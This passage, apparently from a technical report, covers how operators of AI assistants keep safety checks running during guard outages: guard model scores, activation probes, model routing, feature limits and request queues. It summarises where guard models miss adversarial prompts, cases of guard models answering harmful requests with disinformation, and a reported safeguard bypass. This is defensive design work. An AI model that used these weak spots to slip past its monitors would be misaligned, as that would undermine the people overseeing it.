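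The table gives F1 scores for five of them on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and WildJailbreak, a set of attacks.

| Guard | Harmless prompts, F1 | Attacks, F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's hosted filter | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.636 | 1.0–1.5 s |
| Enkrypt AI's hosted service | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| Enkrypt AI's small classifier | 0.819 | 0.857 | 0.04 s |
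| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.857 | 0.895 | 7.9–8.6 s |

Azure's filter made no mistakes on the harmless prompts but missed most of the attacks. Claude did best of the five on the attacks but took about eight seconds, and few chat users would wait that long twice per message. Across all the tests, average times ranged from 0.04 to 8.9 seconds. A small classifier on the operator's own hardware was only slightly faster than the quickest hosted services, so the main reason to have one is that it still works when those services are unavailable.

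The results don't establish a general rule. Enkrypt AI's service beat Claude on PHTest, scored within about 0.05 of it on WildJailbreak, and was more than 100 times faster. Some guards may be better than others with no trade-off. But Enkrypt AI employs all the researchers, and several of them also helped create one of the attack sets, so its products might score lower in an independent test.

A larger worry is that published scores may overstate how well any guard handles new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guards on 1,445 prompts, including 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on the new ones. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful requests that sounded like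 ordinary business or research, so accuracy may have dropped because the new prompts were harder, because the guard had been trained on the public ones, or both.

In the study, Llama Guard 3 1B was also more accurate than the 8B version (59.9% to 48.4%), and Google's ShieldGemma 2B was more accurate than its 9B version (62.4% to 54.7%). Most of the test prompts were harmful, however, so a guard that blocked indiscriminately would have scored well. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts but correctly allowed only 64.1% of the harmless ones, while the 8B version caught 21.8% and allowed 97.3%. An operator who picked the 1B model for its higher accuracy would block more than a third of harmless prompts if its traffic resembled the test.

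ShieldGemma is a better example of a small model outperforming a larger one. The 2B version caught 44.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.2% for the 9B version, and the two allowed nearly the same share of harmless ones. But ShieldGemma's accuracy varied by about 20 points with the wording of its instructions, so even this result depends on the setup.

### When a guard answers the question

Young also found two guards that sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of labelling them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Their answers included disinformation and scripts for manipulating people. Young's explanation is that developers built these guards from general-purpose assistants, and some prompts make them act like assistants again.

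The percentages are approximate because Young used software to pick out long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand. The test also limited each response to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

Such a response reaches the user only if the gateway passes it on. The more likely problem is that it contains no verdict, so a gateway that blocks only when it finds the word "unsafe" would let the prompt through. The local guard therefore needs its own rule for failing open or closed, as the rented service does.

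An operator can also choose a guard that can't write free-form text. An encoder, for example, returns only numbers. Fedorov and colleagues limited the compressed Llama Guard's output vocabulary to 20 tokens, including "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. They did this to save memory, but it also means the model can write almost nothing else.

### Reading the main model's own activations

A probe can check a conversation without a separate guard model. As the main model processes each token, its layers produce thousands of intermediate numbers known as activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score:

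score = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses probes in the second generation of its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single token can produce a misleading spike, so the team averaged the score over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in operation. Training also gave the most weight to the points where the probe's score was highest. Otherwise, the probe would have learned to flag the harmless openings of conversations that turn harmful later.

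A probe takes very little compute because it uses activations the main model has already calculated. On a 27-billion-parameter model, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a separate four-billion-parameter guard.

The team tested its probe on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a very small separate classifier and nearly as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which could matter for an assistant used by chemists.

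In the full system, the probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier, and the final score combines both results. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first generation increased refusals by 0.38% and computation by 23.7%.

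Suppose the separate classifier in a system like this goes down. If the operator blocks everything the probe would have sent to it, refusals rise from 0.05% to 5.5%. If the operator allows it all, the probe stops nothing. A better plan is to store a second, higher threshold for when the probe runs alone, such as the 0.1% setting in Anthropic's tests.

A probe keeps working during a network outage because it runs where the main model runs. A fault in the model server stops the probe, but it usually stops the answers too. Answers could go out unchecked if the operator then switches to a backup main model without its own probe. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that a probe works only with the activations of the model it was trained on. It also notes that a probe can't screen a prompt before the main model starts processing it, or protect a rented model whose provider keeps the activations private.

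### Shared causes and shared misses

A fallback is most useful when it fails independently of the service it replaces. Suppose a rented service and a local guard are each down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages are independent, they will both be down for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of the rented service's outages have a cause that also stops the local guard, they will both be down for at least 4.4 hours, about 20 times as long.

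Some problems could affect both the rented service and the local guard. A surge in traffic might make the rented service time out and then overload the local guard. A faulty configuration file might disable every check on the gateway. Neither guard can check an audio transcript that the gateway can't decode. Running the local guard on the gateway's machine protects against network faults like Cisco's, but it makes the guard and the gateway more likely to fail together when that machine runs out of memory.

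During an outage, protection also depends on whether the local guard and the main model miss the same messages, because the main model can still refuse some of what the guard lets through. Suppose that, of the same 200 harmful messages, the guard catches 160 and the main model alone would refuse 150. If their misses are unrelated, about ten messages get through both. If the guard's 40 misses are all among the 50 messages the main model would answer, 40 get through. Llama Guard 3's earlier results on softly worded requests suggest that the outcome would be closer to the worse case.

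If the local guard misses only what the rented service would also have missed, the outage lets nothing new through. Such overlap in misses is a drawback, however, for an operator who runs two guards together and expects one to catch what the other misses.

Guard models tend to miss the same prompts. In Young's study, 291 of the 1,445 prompts got past at least seven of the ten models. If the models' errors had been independent, we would expect about 140, given their individual scores.

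Shared training data is one plausible reason. *TRACE* lists HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations published by Anthropic, among the training data for both ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard. Distillation creates a closer link, because the small model also learns the large one's mistakes. da Cruz Filho and colleagues found two blind spots in their teacher model, one of them for personal data, and corrected the labels before training. They warn that the student models would have inherited any blind spots they missed.

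Guards with different training can also lack the same knowledge. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is about misleading investors, but a general guard may not flag it. The paper's guard, trained on financial, medical and legal terms, beat the widely used WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers in these fields. The team labeled its data with models from three developers, so that one developer's misunderstanding of a term would be less likely to decide the label.

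Combining guards that read different inputs may help more than combining guards from different developers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe, which reads the main model's internal activations, and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers, although all had similar training data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. An operator that hosts its own main model could therefore run a probe and a small encoder together during an outage, with little extra compute.

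### Tightening the threshold

An operator can make up for a weaker guard by lowering its threshold, which catches more harmful messages but also causes more false alarms. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' models have separate thresholds for different categories, so the operator can lower only some of them. For a homework assistant, the operator might make theLLM guard much stricter about self-harm and keep the fraud threshold unchanged.

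Qwen3Guard's built-in strict mode makes the same change, and whether it helps depends on the operator's policy. For the 0.6B model, strict mode raises F1 from 76.9 to 90.8 on Aegis, a test with a strict definition of harm, but lowers it from 77.7 to 65.1 on ToxicChat, which is more permissive. An operator with a permissive policy would annoy many users by switching to strict mode.

YouTube did something similar in 2020. Its software normally flagged videos for people to review. When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in March, YouTube let the software remove more videos without them. Removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first three months of the year to about 11.4 million in the next three, according to YouTube's transparency report. That August, the company said it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. In sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism,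 it accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals. YouTube reinstated about half of the videos they appealed, compared with about a quarter in the previous quarter. That comes to at most about 170,000 videos, or 1.5% of those removed. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, because many people whose videos are wrongly removed never appeal. The figures also don't include harmful videos that stayed up, so they can't show how many more harmful videos YouTube caught.

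The YouTube case is good evidence that stricter automation produces more mistakes, but weak evidence of how many a small guard would make. YouTube lost its human reviewers but still had its full-strength software, while an operator in an outage has to rely on a weaker model. YouTube's arrangement also lasted for months, so appeals could correct some errors, whereas a chat user whose question is wrongly blocked for 20 minutes will probably just leave.

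YouTube generally did not issue strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos it removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. The same precaution would work well for an AI assistant, whose operator could avoid suspending accounts based on blocks the local guard makes at its stricter setting.

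## What does limiting the assistant's features achieve?

An operator can switch off the functions that need a missing check instead of replacing the check. If the service that scans images goes down, the assistant can stop accepting images while text conversations continue with their usual checks.

Suppose 600 of the 10,000 daily messages in the earlier example include an image, and 30 of those 600 are harmful. Disabling image input blocks all 30, along with 570 harmless messages, some of which users can resend as text. Refusing all traffic would block 9,800 harmless messages.

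Limiting features works best when the failed check covers a single function. The main text check covers every message, so if it fails, only closing the chat would entirely remove the need for it. Limiting features then reduces the harm the conversation can do but leaves its messages unchecked.

### What each limit removes

| Limit | What users lose | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
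| No images or files | Questions about photos, summaries of uploads | Harmful images, instructions hidden in uploads | Harmful text |
| Listed topics only | Help with anything else | Misuse unrelated to the product | Misuse within the listed topics |
| Prewritten replies only | Answers to unusual questions | Harmful text the model might write | Replies that don't fit the question |
| No open-ended role-play | Interactive fiction, companion chat | Harmful content framed as a story | The same request made directly |
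| A teenager's settings for everyone | Some material meant for adults | Graphic, sexual and self-harm content | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| A less capable model | Quality on difficult tasks | Help that only the stronger model can give | Help that either model can give |

Outside material can still reach an assistant by other routes when uploads are disabled. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, connected services, web search results and files among the things the company's safety checks review. An operator who can no longer check such material would have to close all these routes. Agents also have tools that act on the world, and these need their own limits.

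Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A developer can remove an upload button, but users can start role-play in any text box. An app with a separate character mode can turn that mode off, while a general assistant has to rely on its main model to recognise and decline role-play. Banning role-play in a companion app effectively closes the service.

Prewritten replies need no output check but, as the simulations of vetted answers showed, they cover only a small share of general chat.

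### Serving a less capable model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on its answers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered it instead.

Anthropic's reason for using a substitute model is that some answers are dangerous only when a very capable model writes them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Opus 5, which had become the substitute for biology by August, cannot give a malicious user as much help.

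Anthropic's apps rerun a flagged request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Opus has its own safety systems, which may also block the request.

This switch happens when the classifier flags a request. If an outage kept the classifier from returning a verdict, the request would not be flagged or sent to Opus. An operator who wanted to use a weaker model during an outage would need a different rule, such as sending that model every request without a verdict.

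That rule would affect far more people. At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. During a complete classifier outage, the weaker model would have to handle every session, because the operator could no longer tell which requests were risky.

Even so, most users would probably prefer a weaker model to none. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the realistic alternative to occasional switching was Opus all the time, rather than Fable 5 without safeguards. During an outage, users would have only Opus for a few hours.

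The substitute must be a model the operator would accept running without the failed check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family comes close to this arrangement. OpenAI says on a help page that some requests to the Sol and Terra models go through an additional safety check, which can take extra time. The user may be able to retry on Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use this check. Luna remains subject to OpenAI's other safeguards, and this control does not switch models silently.

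OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, used to switch models automatically when a request showed signs of suspicious cyber activity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how it sent these requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that field, and showed the user a notice.

A weaker model gives no extra protection when it can do the harmful task just as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a reported safeguard bypass that produced a demonstration of how to exploit one software vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A model also doesn't need to be advanced to write abusive messages or encourage self-harm.

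An older model may also be easier to trick. One of Anthropic's outside partners found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests more robust than those of any other model it tested, including Opus 4.8. That comparison included Fable 5's classifiers, so it doesn't show which model would be harder to trick during an outage.

### How often Fable 5 handed over its work

The best independent figures on this routing come from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents. The team gave twelve models 89 command-line tasks under three levels of security restrictions, with three attempts per task at each level, for a total of 801 trials per model. For Fable 5, they kept Anthropic's default of sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8, because organisations would normally deploy it that way.

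Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of all requests in Fable 5's trials. It handled 12.9% of the trials alone and shared another 14.7% with Fable 5, which handled the remaining 72.4% alone. The agent software detected nothing unusual when the model switched.

Anthropic's own figure for the same benchmark was 20.9% of trials. The gap may be partly due to a stricter cyber classifier, which Anthropic trained after launch in response to the reported bypass. Both figures are far above the 5% of ordinary sessions, probably because the benchmark includes security and protein-design tasks. An operator therefore can't use another service's traffic to estimate how much routing would affect its own service.

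The study measured how often Opus 4.8 was used in place of Fable 5. It did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, which would require running the same tasks on Fable 5 with the routing switched off. If success in the affected trials fell by ten percentage points, for example, overall success would fall by about 2.8 points. If an outage sent every request to Opus 4.8 and the same loss applied to all the tasks, overall success would fall by ten points.

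There is better evidence that switching to a substitute model keeps work going. About 221 of Fable 5's trials included a switch to Opus 4.8, and refusals ended only seven of Fable 5's trials. With Claude Opus 5, every refusal ended the trial, which happened 39 times. Fable 5 and Opus 5 have different safeguards, so the comparison is rough.

Changing models could not prevent refusals in every task. In one protein-design task, Opus 4.8 was already answering every request when it refused to continue, and every other Claude model in the study also refused that task.

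Later models still use this kind of routing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes sending that model's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5 in most Claude applications. Opus 5 also hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Companies that build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up the substitute themselves. If they don't, a blocked request to Fable 5 or 5.1 returns status code 200 with a stop reason, according to Anthropic. An application that checks only the status code will miss the block, just as it would miss that an Azure answer was unfiltered.

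Operators can also restrict fewer harmless questions by making the trigger more precise. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier to allow more harmless questions, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. During a classifier outage, the weaker model would again get every biology question.

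### Cautious answers from known facts

An operator can also keep the main features running but restrict what an answer may contain. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant built this way at Airbnb. It handles millions of conversations a month in eleven languages.

A large model plans each response. In up to three steps, it looks up policies and account details, works out which booking the customer means, and decides whether to offer an action such as a cancellation. It then gives a smaller model the relevant facts, sources and permitted actions, and the smaller model writes the reply.

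If the planning model runs out of steps, makes an invalid tool call or receives contradictory results, the assistant gives a conservative answer based on the information it already has. This fallback cannot bypass safety routing, and its reply can refer only to actions on the approved list. The company's software blocks any other action before the customer sees it.

The restriction works well in normal use. When the team replayed old conversations, the previous design referred to invalid actions in 2.14% of cases, and the new design did so in none. These figures are for the whole assistant, not just its fallback.

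The assistant also records why each fallback happened. It logs timeouts and malformed tool results as infrastructure failures, and cases where no action was suitable or the situation was unclear as policy failures. Different teams handle the two kinds of failure.

Airbnb's fallback responds to planning errors rather than the loss of a safety service, but an operator could use the same design when a safety check times out. The approved list would prevent the assistant from making up a refund offer. The smaller model would still write new text, though, so it could produce an insulting or dangerous sentence.

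Caution also makes answers less useful. The researchers looked at 6,945 cases where the old design picked out a particular item, such as a booking, and the new one declined to choose. The new assistant answered correctly without naming an item in only 47.75% of these cases. It asked a clarifying question in 1.43% and passed the customer to a person in 3.87%. Most of the rest were general answers that were not fully correct. These cases did not test the fallback itself, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't expect cautious answers to solve most customers' problems.

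### A teenager's settings as the default

OpenAI has used a more protective setting when it lacks information about a user's age. In *Building towards age prediction*, it promised to treat users as under 18 if it was not confident about their age or had incomplete information, and to give adults a way to prove their age.

OpenAI repeated the rule in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), when it began the rollout. Its system estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and what age they have given. The teenage settings reduce exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play.

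OpenAI has since turned these settings into a separate experience, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI moves an account to that experience when its system predicts that the user may be under 18. The page does not repeat the rule for uncertain cases, so the rule may have changed.

An operator could apply a similar default to everyone when a content check goes down. Users who had already proved they were adults could keep any of their usual settings that don't depend on the failed check. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after verification, so a failure of the prediction system need not affect verified users.

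This default protects users only when the system knows that information is missing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. If the system was confident about those users, a rule for uncertain cases would not have helped them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, in which adults were placed in the teenage version and objected to giving more personal details to get out. Applying the teenage settings to everyone would protect the misclassified minors but also restrict every adult.

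The settings must also cover every way into the service. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks whether a teenager who wants a homework answer instead of guidance could get it by switching modes or logging out. A temporary limit would have the same gap if it applied only to signed-in users.

### When the limits themselves fall short

Even if an assistant is limited to a list of permitted topics, something has to decide whether each message's topic is on the list. Airbnb's assistant classifies messages for both safety and eligibility before planning a response. If the same outside service makes both decisions, one outage could disable both.

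A local classifier would keep the topic limit working, though it would make mistakes of its own. A menu needs no classifier, because the user chooses an option such as "Change my booking" instead of writing a message for the assistant to interpret. The menu must lead to prewritten replies or fixed forms, because if it opens an ordinary chat, the user can ask about anything.

Harmful requests can also fall within a permitted topic. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A question about that work could come from a medical student or from someone looking for a poison, and a rule that allows medical questions would allow both. Ordinary advice can be harmful too, and the small guards described earlier missed most harmful medical, legal and financial advice.

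Limiting an assistant's features removes some of the risk of running it without safety services. A pharmacy assistant, for example, could show approved dosage leaflets but stop writing individual advice. This would prevent the model from inventing a dose, though a reader could still misuse the leaflet. Where the model still writes freely, protection depends on its own refusals and any checks that still work.

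Limits can also turn away people who urgently need help. Someone who tells a homework assistant that they want to die may get a message that the topic is unavailable. A ban on all discussion of self-harm would block requests for support as well as requests for methods.

Part of the remedy is to keep crisis information available when other features are limited. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes showing local helplines in ChatGPT and the video app Sora through a partnership with ThroughLine. During an outage, an operator could show every user a stored helpline notice without having to detect who is in distress. It could also make the notice more prominent when a message contains certain keywords, without blocking the message. A false alarm would then take a few seconds of the user's time, whereas wrongly blocking a message could cut off the conversation. A helpline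 number is still less helpful than a good conversation for someone who is unwilling or unable to call.

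## When is it better to hold a request than to answer it?

An operator can also hold a request until the safety service returns and then check it as usual. This preserves the full safety check and all of the assistant's capabilities, but the user has to wait. Holding makes sense when the result will still be useful after the wait and the service can clear the backlog once it returns.

### Where the request waits

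The simplest method is to hold the prompt. The gateway saves it, notifies the user that an answer will come later, and sends it to the safety service once that service is working again. The main model doesn't run in the meantime, so the operator doesn't pay for answers to prompts that the check would have blocked. Users keep whatever they wrote or uploaded, but they have to wait for the outage to end and then for the answer.

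Held requests take up little storage, about half a gigabyte for 10,000 prompts of 50 KB each. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the held text hasn't been through the filter that removes card numbers, and an operator that promises not to keep conversations would break that promise by holding them. Encrypting the text and deleting it when the request is released reduces the risk.

The operator can instead let the main model write the answer and withhold it until the check is done. The user then waits less after the outage, because only the check remains. However, the operator pays for some answers that nobody will see, and stores more private text. This method is also unsafe for an agent with working tools, which could send an email while still preparing its answer.

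Some products withhold text briefly in normal use. In the default mode of Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the system collects a chunk of the answer and checks it before showing it. LiveKit's *LLM powered content filter*, an example for voice assistants, waits for a complete sentence and has a second model judge it. Microsoft also offers an asynchronous option that shows text immediately and checks it in the background, so the user has already seen any text that fails the check.

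Human reviewers can judge what a message means, and requests can be sent to them however long the outage lasts. But if a review takes 30 seconds, a service with 50 requests a second needs 1,500 reviewers working at once. If a local guard model sends them only the most doubtful 1% of requests, 15 reviewers can keep up, but the guard model alone checks the other 99%. Reviewers also read messages that users may have expected only software to see.

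### How long the backlog lasts

Suppose a service receives 50 requests a second and holds all of them during a 20-minute outage. When the safety service returns, 60,000 requests are waiting. New ones keep arriving, so only the capacity left over after serving them can reduce the backlog:

time to clear = backlog / (capacity − arrival rate)

With capacity for 80 requests a second, 30 a second are spare, and the backlog takes 60,000 / 30 = 2,000 seconds to clear.

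| Capacity per second | Spare per second | Time to clear the backlog | Wait for a request that arrives as the outage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80 | 30 | 33 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 100 | 50 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

The last column assumes that the gateway serves requests in order of arrival, so people who arrive after the outage wait behind everyone who arrived during it. At 80 requests a second, users notice a 20-minute outage for 53 minutes.

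The bottom row matches a rule in *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, that recovering from an hour's outage takes double the system's capacity for another hour. The top row applies to an operator that rents a safety service with a quota just above its normal traffic. That operator should find out before an outage whether the vendor would raise the limit.

The main model also needs spare capacity if the gateway holds prompts during an outage. If the safety service can check 80 requests a second but the main model can answer only 55, the backlog takes 3 hours 20 minutes to clear. Withholding answers instead avoids this bottleneck, because the main model keeps working during the outage.

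### Why the backlog may never clear

The calculation assumes that each person sends a request once, but software often times out and sends the request again. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that OpenAI's Python library does this twice by default. If every request times out and the gateway still checks the abandoned copies, 50 requests a second become 150. If the service can handle only 80 a second, its backlog then grows by 70 a second, even though the outage is over.

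Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* warns against retrying at several levels, because the attempts multiply. If an application makes three attempts and a gateway makes up to six for each, one message can produce 18 checks.

Engineers call this kind of breakdown a metastable failure. A temporary shock overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) described the idea, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found 21 likely cases in public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. The usual remedy was to reduce the load, for example by dropping requests.

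Huang and colleagues also say that a system avoids the problem if its normal load stays below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work or shrink the capacity. With two retries, each request can become three, so a service that can handle 80 requests a second is safe only below about 27. At 50 a second, it may run well for months and still fail to recover from a bad enough outage.

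Zhang and Wang produced the same failure in vLLM, widely used software for running language models. Their result is relevant because many guard models are language models. The call rate started at 60% of capacity, rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned to 60%. Without retries, all three tested models recovered within 12 minutes, but with up to three retries per call, no call that arrived in those 12 minutes got a complete answer within 14 minutes of arriving.

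A smaller surge, at 1.5 times capacity, did no lasting damage even with retries. It left about 54 seconds' worth of work, less than the 120 seconds clients waited before giving up. The larger surge left about 182 seconds' worth. In the example above, 60,000 requests are 750 seconds' worth of work at 80 a second, far longer than most software waits.

With retries on, cancelling the work when a client gave up raised delivery only to between 12% and 38%, and service never recovered during the test. When the researchers traced one model's work, they found that retries typically reached the front of the queue less than half a second before they timed out. The engine started on them, the clients gave up, and the next retries went to the back of the queue.

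Something similar happened at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Engineers fixed the original database fault at 2:25 am. A system that manages physical servers then had so many connections to renew that the renewals timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The system started to recover only after engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of its machines at 4:14 am, and it finished renewing the connections by 5:28 am.

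A checking service can also overload the systems it depends on when it restarts. In June 2025, many tasks in Google's Service Control, which checks requests against policies, restarted at once and overwhelmed the database they used. Recovery in one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reposted.

### Keeping the queue useful

An expiry time stops the service from working on requests that no longer matter. If held requests expire after two minutes, at most 6,000 can be waiting when the outage ends. At 80 a second, they take 200 seconds to clear instead of 2,000. But about 54,000 requests will have expired by then, and the operator should promptly tell the users who sent them so they can decide whether to try again.

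Serving the newest requests first helps people who are still waiting. Maurer's *Fail at Scale* says Facebook's servers normally took requests in order but switched to newest-first when a queue started to form, because whoever sent an old request might already have left. Newest-first doesn't clear the backlog any faster. In the example, new arrivals are served almost immediately and the other 30 checks a second go to the backlog, which still takes 33 minutes to clear. The first person held now waits 53 minutes instead of 20.

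The Amazon Builders' Library describes a close substitute, in which the system moves old messages to a separate queue and works through them once it has caught up with new ones. It makes sense for a chat assistant to apply either rule to whole conversations, since it could otherwise answer "Actually, make it shorter" before it has seen the original request.

Limiting retries addresses the feedback loop directly. Zhang and Wang tested a retry budget that refused most retries once they exceeded 10% of first attempts. Service recovered on all three models, but on the one they studied most closely, only about half the calls from the surge got an answer. They also tried attaching each retry to the copy of the call that was already in the engine. Every call then got an answer, though between a third and a half of those from the surge were late. When the system cancelled work as soon as a client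 disconnected, retries had nothing to attach to and service didn't recover, but waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed this.

*FailureAtlas* (2026) describes how agents that all retry at the same fixed interval hit a recovering provider in waves. It recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay.

Better still, the gateway can remove the client's reason to retry by queuing the request, returning a receipt number and closing the connection. The application can collect the result later. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* recommends this kind of queue for work that doesn't need an immediate reply, but warns against backlogs of requests that clients have already abandoned.

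Admission control means refusing new requests when the system can't handle them in time. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge, the server recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests but not if it could hold 150. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to work through, which is within the clients' five-second limit, but a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so clients give up long before the server reaches their requests.

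This suggests that the queue should hold no more requests than the service can handle in the time clients will wait. At 80 requests a second and a 60-second limit, that ceiling is 4,800. The actual limit should be well below it. When Zhang and Wang set the engine's queue limit at exactly this ceiling, service recovered in only half the runs. With a limit of about 30% of the ceiling, it recovered in every run but answered only 41% of the calls from the surge.

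Agents need more care because each one sends another request soon after the last is answered. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied engines that keep the results of processing a conversation in memory, so the next turn doesn't have to start from the beginning. A turn halfway through a session needed about 0.15 seconds of processing with those results in memory and two seconds without them. When too many sessions are active, they push each other's results out of memory, which slows every turn and makes still more sessions pile up.

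In 12 pairs of tests, both runs had identical traffic except that one got five minutes of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the extra sessions stayed slow until the end, more than an hour later. Restricting new sessions ended the slowdown in one of seven comparable runs, while pausing sessions already under way ended it in all seven within minutes. An operator that releases hundreds of held agent sessions at once could create the same kind of burst in its main model. It should release a few at a time and be ready to pause some of them between turns.

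### What can wait

Batch jobs, scheduled reports and overnight tasks are good to hold because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. Their expiry times can be based on their deadlines. For example, a report due at 9:00 that takes 40 minutes to produce has to leave the queue by 8:20. After an outage, this work should go behind live requests. During the October 2025 incident, AWS slowed background jobs on one of its services so that requests with someone waiting for a reply got the remaining capacity.

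Some requests are worth accepting even when the backlog is long. For its shop, Amazon prefers to take orders and process them late, starting with the most urgent, according to Amazon Builders' Library. An assistant that accepts insurance claims or refund requests could do the same, since a customer would usually rather have a late decision than fill in the form twice.

Live chat requests can't be held for long. Someone who asks how to reset a password will probably leave within a few minutes, and an answer half an hour later is of little use. A local guard model or a set of vetted answers serves that person better than a queue.

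Holding is most dangerous for messages about self-harm. A person in crisis who reads "We'll reply when our systems are back" may not return. The operator often can't tell which held messages are urgent, because the service that would recognise them is down. The operator can include the stored helpline notice described earlier in every holding message, and use a local keyword list to send likely emergencies straight to a human responder. The list will miss some urgent messages, which is a strong reason not to hold general conversation.

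### Checking again on release

A held action can become wrong while it waits, even if the request hasn't changed. The AWS outage began this way. A program checked that its plan for routing traffic was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays. By the time it applied its plan, another program had installed a newer one, which the old plan overwrote. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database. Customers could not make new connections to it for nearly three hours.

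The customer who asked an assistant to email a contract summary to a colleague could have a similar problem. During a two-hour wait, the colleague might leave the company, the customer might lose access to the file, or someone might upload a new version of the contract. The safety service would probably still approve the text of the email, because none of these changes would appear in it.

The gateway should therefore store the facts the action depends on, such as the user's identity, the recipient and the version of the file. Just before the action runs, it should confirm that the user still has permission and that those facts still hold, then get a new verdict under the current policy. If something has changed, or if a person approved the action before the wait, the assistant should ask again. A withheld answer needs similar checks if it includes a price, an appointment time or anything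 else that may have changed.

The action may also have happened already. The customer may have emailed the summary themselves while waiting, or the application may have submitted the request twice. If every copy of a request has the same identifier, the gateway can recognise duplicates and run only one. Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's Python library doesn't send such an identifier by default, but if the developer adds one, the library reuses it for each retry. The gateway can't use an identifier to detect an email the customer sent from their own account, so after a long wait the assistant should ask before it sends anything.

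## What can an agent still do when its actions cannot be checked?

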